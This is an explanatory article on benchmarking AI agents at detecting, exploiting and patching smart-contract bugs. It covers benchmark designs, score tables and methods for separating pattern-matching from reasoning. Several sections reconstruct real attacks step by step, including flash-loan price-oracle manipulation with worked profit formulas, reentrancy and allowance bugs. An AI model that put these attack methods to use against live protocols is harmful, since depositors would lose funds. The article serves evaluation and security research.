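# Testing whether AI can find complex smart-contract bugs

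## Smart contracts and how AI agents are tested on them

A smart contract is a program, stored on a blockchain, that holds and moves assets by fixed rules. A protocol is a set of smart contracts that together provide a financial service, such as lending or exchange. A bug in a protocol can let a stranger take its money. AI agents (language models that use tools to work through a task in many steps) now find and exploit some of these bugs, and several groups have built tests to measure how well they do it.

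An agent that scores well on such a test may have worked out how someone could abuse the protocol's economics, meaning the way the protocol sets prices, counts shares or values debts. Or it may have recognised a familiar defect without understanding how the protocol works. The score is the same either way, but an agent that only recognises familiar defects will not help much with a protocol whose flaw nobody has described yet.

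### Contracts and transactions

Ethereum is a blockchain built to run smart contracts. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a guide on its website, describes a contract as code plus data at a particular address. The guide compares a contract to a vending machine, which takes the right money and releases the chosen snack without a shopkeeper. Its example contract sells cupcakes. The `purchase` function checks that the buyer has sent enough ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency) and that enough cupcakes remain, then changes two balances. Only the owner can run the `refill` function, which adds stock.

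A person uses a contract by sending a transaction that specifies the contract, the function to run, the inputs and any currency to send. That contract may call others, which may call more, so one transaction can pass through an exchange, a lender and several tokens. If a condition fails partway through, the blockchain undoes every earlier step and restores everyone's holdings. The sender loses only the processing fee, which is still charged, according to the developer platform Alchemy.

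Attackers can have their own code cancel the whole attempt if it turns out to make no profit. *From Transactions to Exploits* (2026), a paper on reconstructing attacks automatically, examined more than 300 incidents and found contracts deployed by the attacker in over 90% of them. Because an attack on a smart contract is usually itself a program, it is a natural exercise for an agent that can code.

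Anyone can inspect a public blockchain. The documentation for Solidity, a widely used smart-contract language, warns in its *Security Considerations* that everything in a contract is visible, even variables marked private. Contracts can still be hard to read, because the blockchain stores compiled bytecode and not every team publishes its source code. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an academic benchmark, collects 541 past attacks. The victim's source code was public in 425 of them, and in the other 116 an agent has to work from decompiled bytecode.

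According to *Smart contract security*, another guide on Ethereum's website, developers usually cannot change a contract once they have deployed it, and victims recover little of what thieves take.

### Pools, loans and prices

An automated exchange pool lets people swap one asset for another without waiting for someone who wants the opposite trade. Depositors put two assets into a contract, x units of one and y of the other, and the contract accepts any trade that keeps the product of the two constant:

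x · y = k

Someone who pays in an amount Δx therefore receives Δy = y·Δx / (x + Δx), if we ignore fees. The pool's current price is x/y. Uniswap, an exchange that uses this rule, notes that the larger a trade is relative to the pool, the more it moves the price.

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*. A pool holds 10 ETH and 10 WBTC (a token that stands for bitcoin), so one WBTC costs 1 ETH. A trader pays in 10 ETH, which brings the pool to 20 ETH. To keep the product of the two amounts at 100, the pool must have 5 WBTC left, so the trader receives 5 WBTC at an average of 2 ETH each. The next buyer faces a price of 20/5, or 4 ETH. If the trader had paid in only 0.1 ETH, the price would have risen by about 2%. The rule doesn't take into account the price of WBTC elsewhere. Other traders normally correct a distorted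 price by trading against the pool, but they can't do so until the transaction that distorted it has finished.

A lending protocol cannot sue its borrowers, so it requires collateral worth more than the loan. The loan-to-value ratio is the value of the debt divided by the value of the collateral, and each protocol sets a limit on it. *Risk Parameters*, documentation for the large lending protocol Aave, gives the example of a 75% limit, under which a borrower can take out 0.75 ETH worth of another asset for every 1 ETH worth of collateral. If price changes push the ratio above a second, higher threshold, outsiders may repay the debt and take collateral in exchange.

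All of this depends on knowing what the collateral is worth. A contract cannot look up a price on the internet by itself, so it reads the price from a source called a price oracle. The oracle may be a service that brings in outside data, or just the current ratio of assets in an exchange pool, which is convenient because it is already on the blockchain.

A flash loan is an uncollateralised loan that the borrower must repay within the same transaction. This is safe for the lender because if the borrower doesn't repay, the blockchain undoes the whole transaction, including the loan. Qin and colleagues reported in 2020 that Aave charged 0.09% for flash loans and had more than $1 billion available for them. An attacker can therefore borrow large sums with very little capital of their own.

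Now suppose a lending protocol accepts WBTC as collateral, lends up to 75% of its value, and uses the small pool above as its price oracle. An attacker takes a flash loan of 10 ETH and buys 5 WBTC from the pool, which raises the pool's price from 1 ETH to 4 ETH per WBTC. The attacker then deposits the 5 WBTC as collateral. The protocol values them at 20 ETH and lends the attacker 15 ETH, provided it has that much. The attacker repays the flash loan, keeps the remaining 5 ETH minus a small fee, and abandons the collateral. The lender is left with an unpaid debt of 15 ETH and 5 WBTC that are worth only 5 ETH on any other market.

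Something close to this happened to the lending platform bZx on 18 February 2020. According to Qin and colleagues' reconstruction, the attacker borrowed 7,500 ETH by flash loan and spent 4,417.86 ETH of it on sUSD, a dollar-linked token. The attacker bought some of the sUSD on the two exchanges that bZx used as its price oracle, which made the token look about two and a half times as valuable as it was. The attacker then borrowed 6,799.27 ETH against the sUSD, repaid the flash loan and kept 2,381.41 ETH, all in one transaction.

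This is an economic exploit, an attack that profits from how a protocol sets prices, shares or debts, usually through several dependent steps. The toy version works because the loan depends on the pool's price, which the borrower can move, even though the pool follows its rule and the lender's arithmetic is correct.

### Three known defect types

Other bugs are contained in a few lines of a single contract. A known defect type is a class of bug with a standard description and a recognisable form in code.

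Take a missing permission check first. The `refill` function of the cupcake machine begins with a line that compares the caller with the owner. Delete the line and anyone can refill the machine, which is harmless with cupcakes and ruinous if the function creates or destroys money. In 2023 the `burn` function of a token called SafeMoon, which destroys tokens, did not check whose tokens the caller was destroying, and an attacker made $8.6 million from it. (Huang and colleagues file the case under "input validation" and keep "access control" as a separate category, so even simple bugs do not always have one agreed name.)

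A less obvious bug is reentrancy, in which a function can be called again before its first call has finished. For example, a contract that keeps deposits might have a `withdraw` function that looks up the caller's balance, sends the money and then sets the balance to zero. If the caller is another contract, receiving the money triggers its code, which can call `withdraw` again. The balance still shows the old amount, so the contract sends the money again, and this can repeat until the transaction uses up the processing fee set aside for it. In 2016, an attack of this kind took 3.6 million ETH from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum. Setting the balance to zero before sending the money fixes the bug.

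A classic arithmetic error occurs when a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it. An eight-bit number can go up to 255, and adding one returns it to 0. *Smart contract security* gives the example of a contract that locks deposits for at least a week and lets depositors extend their own wait. An attacker can extend the wait by so much that the unlock date wraps around to zero, then withdraw immediately. Solidity has guarded against this by default since version 0.8.0, but older contracts remain vulnerable unless their programmers added checks.

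A reader who knows these forms can often find the bug without knowing what the contract is for. Economic exploits usually require more understanding, but they can also be recognised by their form. *Smart contract security* lists oracle manipulation on the same page as reentrancy. *SoK* (2021), a survey of decentralised exchanges, names Harvest Finance, Value DeFi and Cheese Bank as victims of oracle manipulation and gives the standard remedies of averaging the price over time or taking it from an external oracle. So an agent that flags a lender for reading a pool's current price may only be matching a pattern. To exploit the flaw, it would also have to work out which pool to manipulate, how much to borrow and whether any profit would remain after fees.

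### What the agents have to do

Early evaluations gave a tool a small contract with a labelled defect and checked whether the tool found it. Researchers tested the first systems built on language models in much the same way. Huang and colleagues note that studies of these systems measured detection and required no working exploit or patch. More recent benchmarks, such as SCONE-bench, give an agent real protocols and many steps to explore and experiment with them.

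Current tests use up to three tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), which announced a benchmark built by that AI developer and the crypto investment firm Paradigm, sets them out:

- **Detect.** The agent reads the code and writes a report. The score is recall, the share of the real bugs that the report contains, where "real" means in practice the bugs that human auditors had already found.
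- **Exploit.** The agent attacks contracts running on a test blockchain and tries to drain their funds. A program checks the result on that blockchain.
- **Patch.** The agent edits the code so that the attack fails and everything else still works.

How much the agent knows at the start depends on the task and the benchmark. In CyberChainBench, the detect task gives the agent little more than a contract's address and a point in the blockchain's history. The exploit task also gives it the bug's type and the function that contains it, so a good score on that task isn't evidence that the agent could have found the bug. On the patch task, the agent gets all of this and the original attack. Developers can patch a live contract only if they planned for it by placing a fixed "proxy" contract in front of code they can replace. This requirement, along with further checks on source code and past usage,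 left Huang and colleagues with 94 of their 541 cases for the patch task.

A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold is the software around it that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The model requests an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the output, and the model chooses what to do next. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source OpenCode. In CyberChainBench, the available actions include fetching a contract's source, decompiling it, reading a stored value at a past date and checking whether a draft exploit makes money. A test score depends on both the model and the scaffold. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, object that EVMbench ran most models only in their own developers' scaffolds, so readers can't tell how much the model and the scaffold each contributed to a score. One of the three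 works at BlockSec, a blockchain security firm, and human auditors have an obvious interest in the results of such comparisons.

Many testers check exploits on a mainnet fork, a local copy of a real blockchain as of a chosen block (a batch of transactions). The agent writes a proof of concept, which is code that carries out the exploit, and the testers run it on the copy, so no real funds move. Blockchain programs are deterministic, so the same transactions from the same starting point always give the same outcome. Peng and colleagues copy the blockchain as it stood one block before a real attack and count a success only if the agent's transactions leave the attacker with a net profit.

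The real balances in a fork matter a great deal for economic exploits. The purchase that quadrupled the price in a pool of 10 ETH and 10 WBTC would move the price by about 0.2% in a pool a thousand times the size, and the attack on the lender would fail. EVMbench instead deploys its contracts on a clean local blockchain, sometimes with mock contracts in place of live ones. This is adequate for testing a missing permission check, which does not depend on pool size, but less adequate for an attack whose profit depends on the state of several protocols at once. A run on a fork can show that an attack works, but not whether the agent worked it out or remembered it.

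### Where the bugs come from

Test builders need code with known bugs, and one of their two main sources is audit contests. On Code4rena, the best-known source in these benchmarks, independent auditors compete to find bugs in a project's code within a fixed period. The published findings then serve as an answer key. One codebase usually yields several bugs, and Peng and colleagues point out that nobody may ever have exploited them.

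The other is DeFiHackLabs, a community collection of real attacks that volunteers have reproduced as proofs of concept that run on mainnet forks. It held 690 reproductions when Huang and colleagues drew on it, and they kept 541 after removing duplicates and incidents they could not resolve. An AI agent first annotated the cases with details such as the faulty function and the type of bug. The researchers then reviewed every case by hand and corrected 141 inconsistencies. The median attacker took $49,000, while the mean was $2.1 million.

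Audit contests and DeFiHackLabs are both biased samples of bugs. Contests contain the bugs that skilled people found in a limited time, and DeFiHackLabs contains the ones that someone exploited for profit. Neither includes bugs that everyone has overlooked. Both are also public, and DeFiHackLabs includes working attack code, so a model may have been trained on the answers before anyone tests it.

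## What makes a smart-contract bug complex

A high score means little if the bugs in the test were easy. People call a smart-contract bug complex for at least four reasons. The code may be large, with many contracts and functions. The exploit may take many steps. The bug may break a rule specific to one protocol, so that the code looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what its designers intended. Or the attack may depend on quantities, such as how much money a pool holds or a lender can lend, and be profitable only when they fall within a certain range. A bug can have one of these properties without the others.

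### Small flaws and long exploits

*Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2023) describes a bug that earned an ethical hacker a $560,000 bounty. It was in the token contract of a project called Redacted Cartel. A token's owner can grant someone an allowance, which is the number of tokens that person may move on the owner's behalf. When that person moves tokens, the contract should reduce the allowance by the same number. But one line of the Redacted Cartel contract looked up the recipient's allowance instead of the caller's. Suppose Alice has let Bob spend 10 of her tokens. Eve asks the contract to move zero tokens from Alice to Bob, which requires no allowance. The contract then sets Eve's allowance to Bob's 10 minus zero, so Eve can take 10 of Alice's tokens.

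The flaw is a single wrong variable, and the attack takes two calls and works in any market conditions. Several rounds of auditing, including checks with automatic tools, still missed the flaw. Every line is valid code, and a reader can spot the mistake only by keeping track of whom each allowance belongs to.

The attack on the lender Euler Finance in March 2023, which cost about $197 million, also began with a small omission. *LogicScan* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a function that let users donate their tokens to the protocol's reserves. The function checked that the donor had enough tokens, but not that the donor's remaining collateral would still cover their debts. The attacker donated their own collateral, which made their account eligible for forced liquidation, then bought the liquidated collateral at a discount and left the protocol with the bad debt. The missing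 check allowed an exploit with several dependent steps, and to find it, a reader has to work out how a donation could harm the protocol.

A lottery run by the exchange PancakeSwap shows how a bug can depend on one protocol's rules. Pending transactions are public, so anyone could see the winning number before it was recorded on the blockchain and pay a higher fee to have their own ticket purchase processed first. To prevent this, the lottery closed ticket sales before the owner submitted the number. The ordinary purchase function rejected purchases after sales closed, but a second function, for buying several tickets at once, still accepted them. Nothing in the second function looks wrong by itself. According to Zhang and colleagues, someone reported the bug before it did any harm.

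A rounding error may be harmless until someone changes the amounts, so an auditor could notice it and reasonably dismiss it. Gingu and Xie, writing for the audit firm OpenZeppelin, describe an attack on the lender zkLend, whose withdrawal function rounded down the number of shares a user had to give up. The attacker started in an empty market with the smallest possible deposit and used flash loans to inflate the number that converts shares into assets. The attacker could then repeatedly withdraw more than they had deposited, because each withdrawal used up only as many shares as the deposit had created. The security firm BlockSec attributes the November 2025 attack on the exchange Balancer V2, in which users lost more than $125 million, to a similarly small loss of precision. There, the attacker used a series of swaps to distort the price of the pool's own token and collected the profit in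 a separate transaction.

The number of steps in an attack isn't a very good guide to its difficulty. Much of the zkLend attack repeated one deposit and withdrawal, whereas each step of the Euler attack relied on a different part of the lending rules. A simple count could still rank the zkLend attack higher. Code size isn't a very good guide either. None of these flaws occupies more than a few lines, and although a larger codebase takes longer to search, it doesn't make a missing permission check any subtler.

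### What automatic tools could detect

Another definition of a complex bug is one that automatic tools can't find. Zhang and colleagues made this distinction in a study of 516 bugs, 462 from Code4rena contests held between April 2021 and June 2022 and 54 from reports on deployed contracts in the first half of 2022. After they removed bugs that an ordinary outside user could not exploit, 341 from the contests and 44 from the reports remained.

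The researchers then listed the 17 types of bug that 37 published tools covered. They called a bug "machine auditable" if any of the tools covered its type, on the generous assumption that the tools never miss bugs of the types they cover. Even so, only 70 of the 341 contest bugs and 9 of the 44 others were machine auditable, about 20% of each set. As a check, they ran two widely used tools on the data, and neither found any of the "machine unauditable" bugs.

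An automatic tool needs a rule for deciding that something has gone wrong, known as a test oracle (unrelated to price oracles). For reentrancy, the tool can check any contract for calls that loop back within a transaction. The Euler bug let users reduce their collateral below what their debts required, and a rule against that makes sense only for a lender. So whether a bug is complex depends mostly on how closely it is tied to the protocol's purpose.

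Whether tools can audit a bug doesn't track how hard it is for people to find. The number of contest auditors who report a bug gives a rough idea of its difficulty, and 52% of the auditable bugs were each reported by only one auditor, compared with 54% of the unauditable ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may already have run the tools before the contest and fixed the auditable bugs that were easy to catch.

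Price-oracle manipulation was the hardest type by this measure. There were at most 16 cases, and 75% of them were each reported by only one auditor. This type accounted for 6% of the unauditable bugs in the contests and 34% of those in deployed contracts. Its share may be higher in deployed contracts because audits tend to miss these bugs or because attackers prefer them for the money.

Since 2023, tools have also begun to find bugs that were previously beyond them. Zhang and colleagues expected this, because five of their seven categories of unauditable bugs, or about 60% of the cases, follow patterns that a future tool could check. *SmartInv* (2024) presents a tool for these bugs, built on language models. It reports 119 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 89,621 contracts, and developers confirmed five of the vulnerabilities as severe. Gao and colleagues compare a contract with rules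 that they extracted from established protocols, and report that their tool detects 94.3% of the vulnerable cases in a set of past attacks. If many lending protocols check a borrower's debts before releasing collateral, then the rule that Euler broke is not specific to Euler, and a tool can look for contracts that omit the check.

*Beyond Detection* (2026), a paper on synthesising attacks, still uses the old division and gives price-oracle manipulation as its example of a bug that requires specialist knowledge. But "unauditable" here describes bugs that the tools of 2017 to 2022 could not find. An agent that finds such a bug in 2026 may have found one that newer tools can also find by comparing code with known patterns.

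### A lender that trusts the pool's price

Price manipulation also shows how much an attack can depend on quantities. In the earlier attack, the lender uses a pool as its price oracle. This time the pool holds R = 100,000 units of token X and 100,000 dollars, so X costs one dollar. The lender again lends a share L = 75% of the collateral's apparent value and has B dollars to lend. An attacker who holds no X spends aR dollars on X in the pool, pledges all of the X, borrows as much as possible and never repays. Here a is the size of the purchase relative to the pool, and we ignore fees.

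After the purchase the pool holds R(1 + a) dollars. The product of its two balances must stay at R², so it holds R/(1 + a) units of X, and the attacker has received the difference:

R − R/(1 + a) = R·a/(1 + a)

The pool's new price is its dollars divided by its X:

R(1 + a) ÷ R/(1 + a) = (1 + a)²

At that price the attacker's X appears to be worth R·a(1 + a) dollars. The lender advances 75% of this or everything it has, whichever is less. Subtracting the cost of the purchase gives the attacker's profit:

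Profit = min(L·R·a(1 + a), B) − aR

With B = 90,000, the result depends heavily on a:

| a | Spent on X | Loan | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $25,000 | $23,438 | −$1,562 |
| 0.333 | $33,333 | $33,333 | $0 |
| 0.704 | $70,416 | $90,000 | $19,584 |
| 1 | $100,000 | $90,000 | −$10,000 |

The small purchase loses money because the attacker pays an average of 1 + a dollars per unit, while the lender values each unit at (1 + a)² dollars and lends only a fraction L = 0.75 of that value. Each dollar spent therefore lets the attacker borrow L(1 + a) dollars, which is more than a dollar only if a is greater than 1/L − 1, or one third. Above that, the profit grows until the lender runs out of money at 0.75·a(1 + a) = 0.9, or a ≈ 0.704. Every further dollar spent on X is lost. The attack is profitable only if the attacker spends between $33,333 and $90,000.

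The attacker must spend more than R/3 to make a profit but can never borrow more than B, so a lender is safe from this strategy if B is below R/3.

All these lenders have the same flaw, and an agent can recognize it from the source code alone, without knowing R or B. Zhang and colleagues wrote a scanner that searches the code for a pattern, namely places where a contract reads data from an exchange. But deciding whether to attack and how much to spend takes economics, using numbers from the state of the blockchain at that moment.

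A lender with little money is safe only against this one strategy. Suppose B is $30,000, which is below the formula's threshold of R/3. The attacker spends $100,000 and receives 50,000 X, which raises the price to $4. The attacker pledges only 10,000 X, which the lender values at $40,000, and borrows the full $30,000. The attacker then sells the other 40,000 X back to the pool for $88,889. The loan and the sale bring in $118,889, for a profit of $18,889. Zhang and colleagues' example of price manipulation, based on an attack on the lender Deus Finance, also ends with the attacker reversing the first trade.

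This matters when building a matched pair, which is two nearly identical test cases of which an attacker can exploit only one. Suppose a tester pairs a lender that has $90,000 with a copy that has $30,000, and relies on the formula to mark the copy as safe. An attacker could still exploit the copy by selling back the spare tokens, so the test would wrongly penalize an agent that found this attack.

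The bZx attacker of February 2020 used another arrangement. Qin and colleagues show that only 900 of the 4,417.86 ETH spent on sUSD was used to move the price on the two exchanges where bZx got its prices. The other 3,517.86 ETH bought sUSD on a third market at the undistorted price, which supplied about 86% of the collateral. The researchers treated the six steps of the attack as an optimisation problem to find the amounts that would have earned the most. They validated one solution that would have earned 4,167 ETH within the computing limits of a block at the time, compared with the attacker's 2,381 ETH. The attacker had found the flaw and a working sequence of steps, but chose amounts that earned at least 1,785 ETH less than that solution.

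*Flashot* (2021) criticises a similar calculation by Qin and colleagues, for an attack on bZx three days earlier, because the calculation used information from later blocks. The criticism doesn't affect the result above, because the later attack took place in a single transaction.

Choosing good amounts doesn't prove that an agent understands the economics, though. Once Qin and colleagues had written down the steps, a standard optimiser needed about 13 milliseconds to find the best amounts. An agent with a mainnet fork can also try many values of a and keep the best one. In CyberChainBench, the instructions for the exploit task tell agents to increase the amounts until profit stops growing, and failed attempts carry no penalty. Huang and colleagues observed that agents usually made many calls without profit, then got a small attack to work and scaled it up to the full amount within a few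 more calls. This suggests that the agents found choosing the steps harder than choosing the amounts. A profitable exploit is better evidence of economic reasoning than a correct label, but some of the profit may come from trial and error.

### Difficulty labels in CyberChainBench

CyberChainBench, which Huang and colleagues published in June 2026, labels each of its 541 incidents easy, medium or hard. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, assigned the labels based on the reference exploit for each incident. An easy exploit has a single step and would take less than 30 minutes to write. A medium exploit has several steps, such as a flash loan followed by trades, and would take between 30 minutes and two hours. A hard exploit chains actions across protocols and would take more than two hours. Of the incidents, 42% are labeled easy, 47% medium and 11% hard.

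On the detect task, an agent earns a point only if it names both the faulty function and the right one of five bug types. The exploit task, in which the agent already knows both, covers 200 of the incidents. Its score is the agent's profit as a share of the original attacker's, up to 100%. Agents have 30 minutes, and their best attempt counts. The Claude models ran in Claude Code, the GPT models in Codex, Gemini in Google's Gemini CLI and the rest in OpenCode. The average scores, in percent, were as follows:

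| Model | Detect: easy | Detect: medium | Detect: hard | Exploit: easy | Exploit: medium | Exploit: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.2 | 34.9 | 27.9 | 39.8 | 50.5 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 | 29.4 | 18.0 | 40.0 | 47.6 | 30.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 34.1 | 26.2 | 41.8 | 46.3 | 25.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.2 | 28.6 | 23.0 | 39.1 | 42.7 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.5 | 40.3 | 36.9 | 25.8 |
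| GLM-5.1 | 22.5 | 14.9 | 6.6 | 32.9 | 19.2 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 36.9 | 19.7 | 26.3 | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.8 | 13.7 | 6.6 | 24.7 | 14.6 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 13.2 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 9.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 0.0 |

All ten models do worse at detection as cases get harder. Huang and colleagues write that all models show "monotonic degradation from easy to hard cases", but this is not true of exploitation or patching. On exploitation, six of the ten do not follow the pattern. The four with the best overall exploit scores, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and the two versions of Claude Opus, do better on medium cases than on easy ones, and the other two do better on hard cases than on medium ones. On patching, five of the ten do better on medium cases than on easy ones. GPT-5.5, for example, scores 19.4% on easy cases, 32.6% on medium ones and 11.1%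 on hard ones.

The reversal may not be real. If the 200 exploit cases have the same mix as the full set, about 84 are easy, 94 medium and 22 hard, and a ten-point gap between groups of that size could be chance. The four models also attempted the same cases, so their results are not independent. Still, there is little sign that medium exploits are harder than easy ones for the strongest models to write once the flaw has been located.

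The labels describe the length of the exploit, as estimated by a model that has already seen it. The finished code shows how much there is to write, but not how long someone would need to notice the flaw. The Redacted Cartel bug would probably count as easy because its exploit takes only two calls. The labels also don't distinguish a long exploit that follows a standard pattern from one that depends on an unusual rule, or show whether the attack is profitable only within a narrow range of amounts. The model that estimated the times was also one of the models under test.

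The labels predict detection surprisingly well, given that the detect task doesn't involve writing an exploit. Perhaps flaws that take long exploits also tend to lie in code with more connections to other contracts, which gives the agent more to search. If so, much of the difficulty of a medium case is in finding the flaw, and the exploit task removes that difficulty by supplying the vulnerable function and the type of flaw. Weaker models still struggle with the extra steps. GPT-5.2 scores 24.7% on easy exploits, 14.6% on medium ones and zero on hard ones.

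The scoring may also account for part of the decline in detection. GPT-5.5 named the right function in 50.8% of cases and the right bug type in 56.4%, but both in only 37.5%. For all the models, the most common mistake about type was to label an accounting error as price manipulation. Huang and colleagues admit that the boundary between the two is ambiguous when an attacker uses a flash loan to exploit faulty arithmetic. Flash loans are typical of medium cases, so agents could understand the bug but lose the point for naming the wrong type more often in medium cases than in easy ones.

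Testers could avoid relying on a model's guesses by defining hard tasks as those no agent solved, but they couldn't use that definition to explain why the agents failed.

### Code complexity and money lost

In 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested whether standard measures of code complexity identify the important bugs, in a project for the AI developer Anthropic and the research training programme MATS. They built SCONE-bench, which contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. For the 48 exploited after 1 January 2025, they compared the money lost with several properties of the code, including the number of lines and functions, the number of separate paths through the code, how deeply its conditions were nested and how much its parts depended on one another.

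The correlations ran from −0.02 to −0.10, where zero means no linear relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The time between a contract's deployment and the attack was also only weakly correlated with the loss, at 0.195 using raw values and −0.042 on logarithmic scales. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the loss depends mainly on how much money the contract held when it was attacked.

With only 48 contracts, a weak relation in either direction remains possible. At least one of the loss figures is also in doubt. Xiao and colleagues cite the options protocol Hegic as a simple contract with an extreme loss of $104 million. *Hegic Options Protocol*, an analysis by the blockchain security firm Verichains, puts the loss at $80,000. If the correlations used plain dollar amounts, an error of this size could distort all of them, though it would matter less on a logarithmic scale. The two accounts agree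 that the bug was simple. According to Verichains, the contract calculated each payment from the share recorded for a "tranche" but did not update that share after a withdrawal. A line that required the tranche to be in the "open" state was also commented out.

The sample also contains only exploited contracts, so it can't be used to determine whether complex code contains bugs that nobody has found. Money lost isn't a measure of difficulty either. A missing check can let an attacker empty a contract that holds a lot of money, and a subtle economic exploit may earn very little if the pool is small.

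The total money an agent steals in a simulation is a poor measure of how hard the bugs were. On attacks that happened after the models' training data ended, the agents in Xiao and colleagues' study exploited 19 vulnerabilities in total, and two of these accounted for 92% of the money. One of the two was in WebKeyDAO, a contract whose developers had set its parameters wrongly.

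## Testing for reasoning with matched pairs and altered code

An agent can find even a hard bug by recognising its form. A tester can tell recognition from understanding by altering the contract and checking whether the agent's verdict changes when it should. This suggests a behavioural definition, in which a system reasons about a contract to the extent that its verdict changes when exploitability changes and stays the same when only the contract's appearance changes.

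In the cupcake machine example, strangers still can't run the `refill` function if the owner renames it `f7`, but they can if the owner deletes the permission check. A system that reasons about the machine should change its verdict only when the owner deletes the check.

The definition excludes what a system writes about its own thinking, because a system can explain a contract correctly and still misjudge it. In *The Deception Delta*, Schefold (2026) tested 22 models on contracts written to hide a way for a privileged party to take everyone's deposits. On one contract, models correctly described the hidden mechanism but accepted the contract's innocent explanation for it and called the contract benign.

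The test measures whether an agent checks that a pattern matters in the protocol at hand, and the agent may use as many patterns as it likes. Human auditors match patterns too. An auditor who sees a lender reading a pool's current price will think of price manipulation at once, having seen it before. The auditor then checks, for example, whether anyone could move the pool's price far enough, or whether some other function limits the loan.

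*Knowledge Over Parameters* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an academic paper on a detector that improves its own rules, gives a simplified rule that leaves out the check. Under this rule, the detector reports any contract that calculates a price from a balance and doesn't average prices over time. This is a sensible starting point, but the detector would also report a lender that has some other protection.

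A system with enough patterns, including patterns for every kind of protection, could pass all these tests without doing anything we would call reasoning. But if it used those patterns to handle every change that matters correctly, it would also be useful on an unfamiliar protocol. How informative a pass is depends on which changes the tester tried.

### Names and comments

The simplest alteration is to rename the contracts, functions and variables and delete the comments. This shows how much a system relies on names and comments, which in some test collections reveal the bugs. The comments in SmartBugs Curated, a collection of 142 vulnerable contracts, list the vulnerable lines and the type of bug. Iuliano, De Vito and Di Nucci (2026), in *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, removed all the comments before testing, as did the earlier study they were repeating.

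Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development*, measured the effect of names using 88 matched pairs of contracts, one defective and one safe. The pairs cover 49 types of defect and come from a test suite that two of the three researchers had built. In the original suite, the file name or a function name identifies the type of defect. The researchers made a second version with those clues removed.

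The researchers tested 15 models that cost at most $5 per million tokens, which ruled out flagship models such as Claude Opus 4.5. They also ran three of the models in compressed form on a laptop, making 18 configurations. Each model received a contract and a prompt and wrote one report without using tools. A program then checked whether the report named the pair's defect or a close match.

The five experiments differed in the names, the prompt and whether the model also received a report from Slither, a traditional tool that checks code against fixed rules. Adding up the counts for all 18 configurations gives these results, in percent:

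| Experiment | Names | Prompt | Recall | Safe partners flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Short | 52.1 | 28.9 | 61.6 |
| 2 | Altered | Short | 30.8 | 23.0 | 53.9 |
| 3 | Altered | Step by step | 22.7 | 16.5 | 53.1 |
| 4 | Altered | Short, with Slither report | 37.8 | 23.7 | 57.0 |
| 5 | Altered | Step by step, with Slither report | 29.4 | 14.3 | 57.5 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of safe partners that the model did not flag. A system that guessed without reading the contracts would score 50%.

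Only the comparison between the first two experiments isolates the effect of the names. Susan and colleagues also cite the lower scores in the other three as evidence that the models rely on names, but those experiments changed the prompt as well. When the names were altered, recall fell in all 18 configurations. Grok 4.1 Fast in reasoning mode found 68% of the defects with the original names and 43% with the altered ones, while the share of safe partners it flagged rose from 23% to 27%. Across all configurations, the gap between recall and the false-flag rate shrank from 23 to 8 percentage points, so most of the models' ability to tell the partners apart seems to have come from the names.

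Some of that loss may not reflect worse understanding. A model got credit only if it named the right type of defect, and the original names often revealed the type. Names can also legitimately indicate what a function is for. An auditor needs that information to notice that a function breaks its own protocol's rules, and would also do worse without it.

The choice of new names also matters. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on C and C++ programs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model running in Codex, produced an input that triggered the bug in 63.3% of runs on the original code, 58.3% after comments were removed, and 66.7% after the code was reformatted. Renaming lowered the rate to 23.3%, which the researchers attribute to the new names misleading the model. A tester who wants to remove clues should use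 neutral names, since misleading ones also test resistance to deception.

Comments seem to have less effect on current models. Schefold cites an experiment by Thornton in which misleading comments changed detection rates by −5% to +4% over 9,366 trials. Schefold suggests that models given the source code can check the comments against it. In Schefold's own tests, the models had only bytecode, so any text left in it was one of their few clues to the contract's purpose.

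Smaller, older models were often unstable under changes of this kind. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) reports that edits that preserved a program's behaviour changed two such models' predictions in 49% of cases. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that most models got worse after four types of edit, but one, UniXcoder, lost only 0.1% on average. Stability alone doesn't show that a system reasons, because a system that calls every program vulnerable would also be stable.

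### Step-by-step prompts

Susan and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to work through intermediate steps before answering. Their prompt told models to identify the rules the contract must never break and then look for a sequence of transactions that breaks one. With this prompt, the models flagged less code than with the short prompt but were no better at telling the partners apart. Recall fell by 8 points and the share of safe partners flagged fell by nearly 7, so balanced accuracy hardly changed.

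This is weak evidence about reasoning, though. The step-by-step prompt also limited reports to risks that someone could realistically exploit, while the test suite includes dead code, outdated compiler versions and poor logging. A model that followed the prompt would leave those out and lose recall. GPT Oss 120b returned 136 of its 176 reports in the wrong format, which probably explains much of its fall in recall from 26% to 7%. Several of the other models already reason at length without being prompted to.

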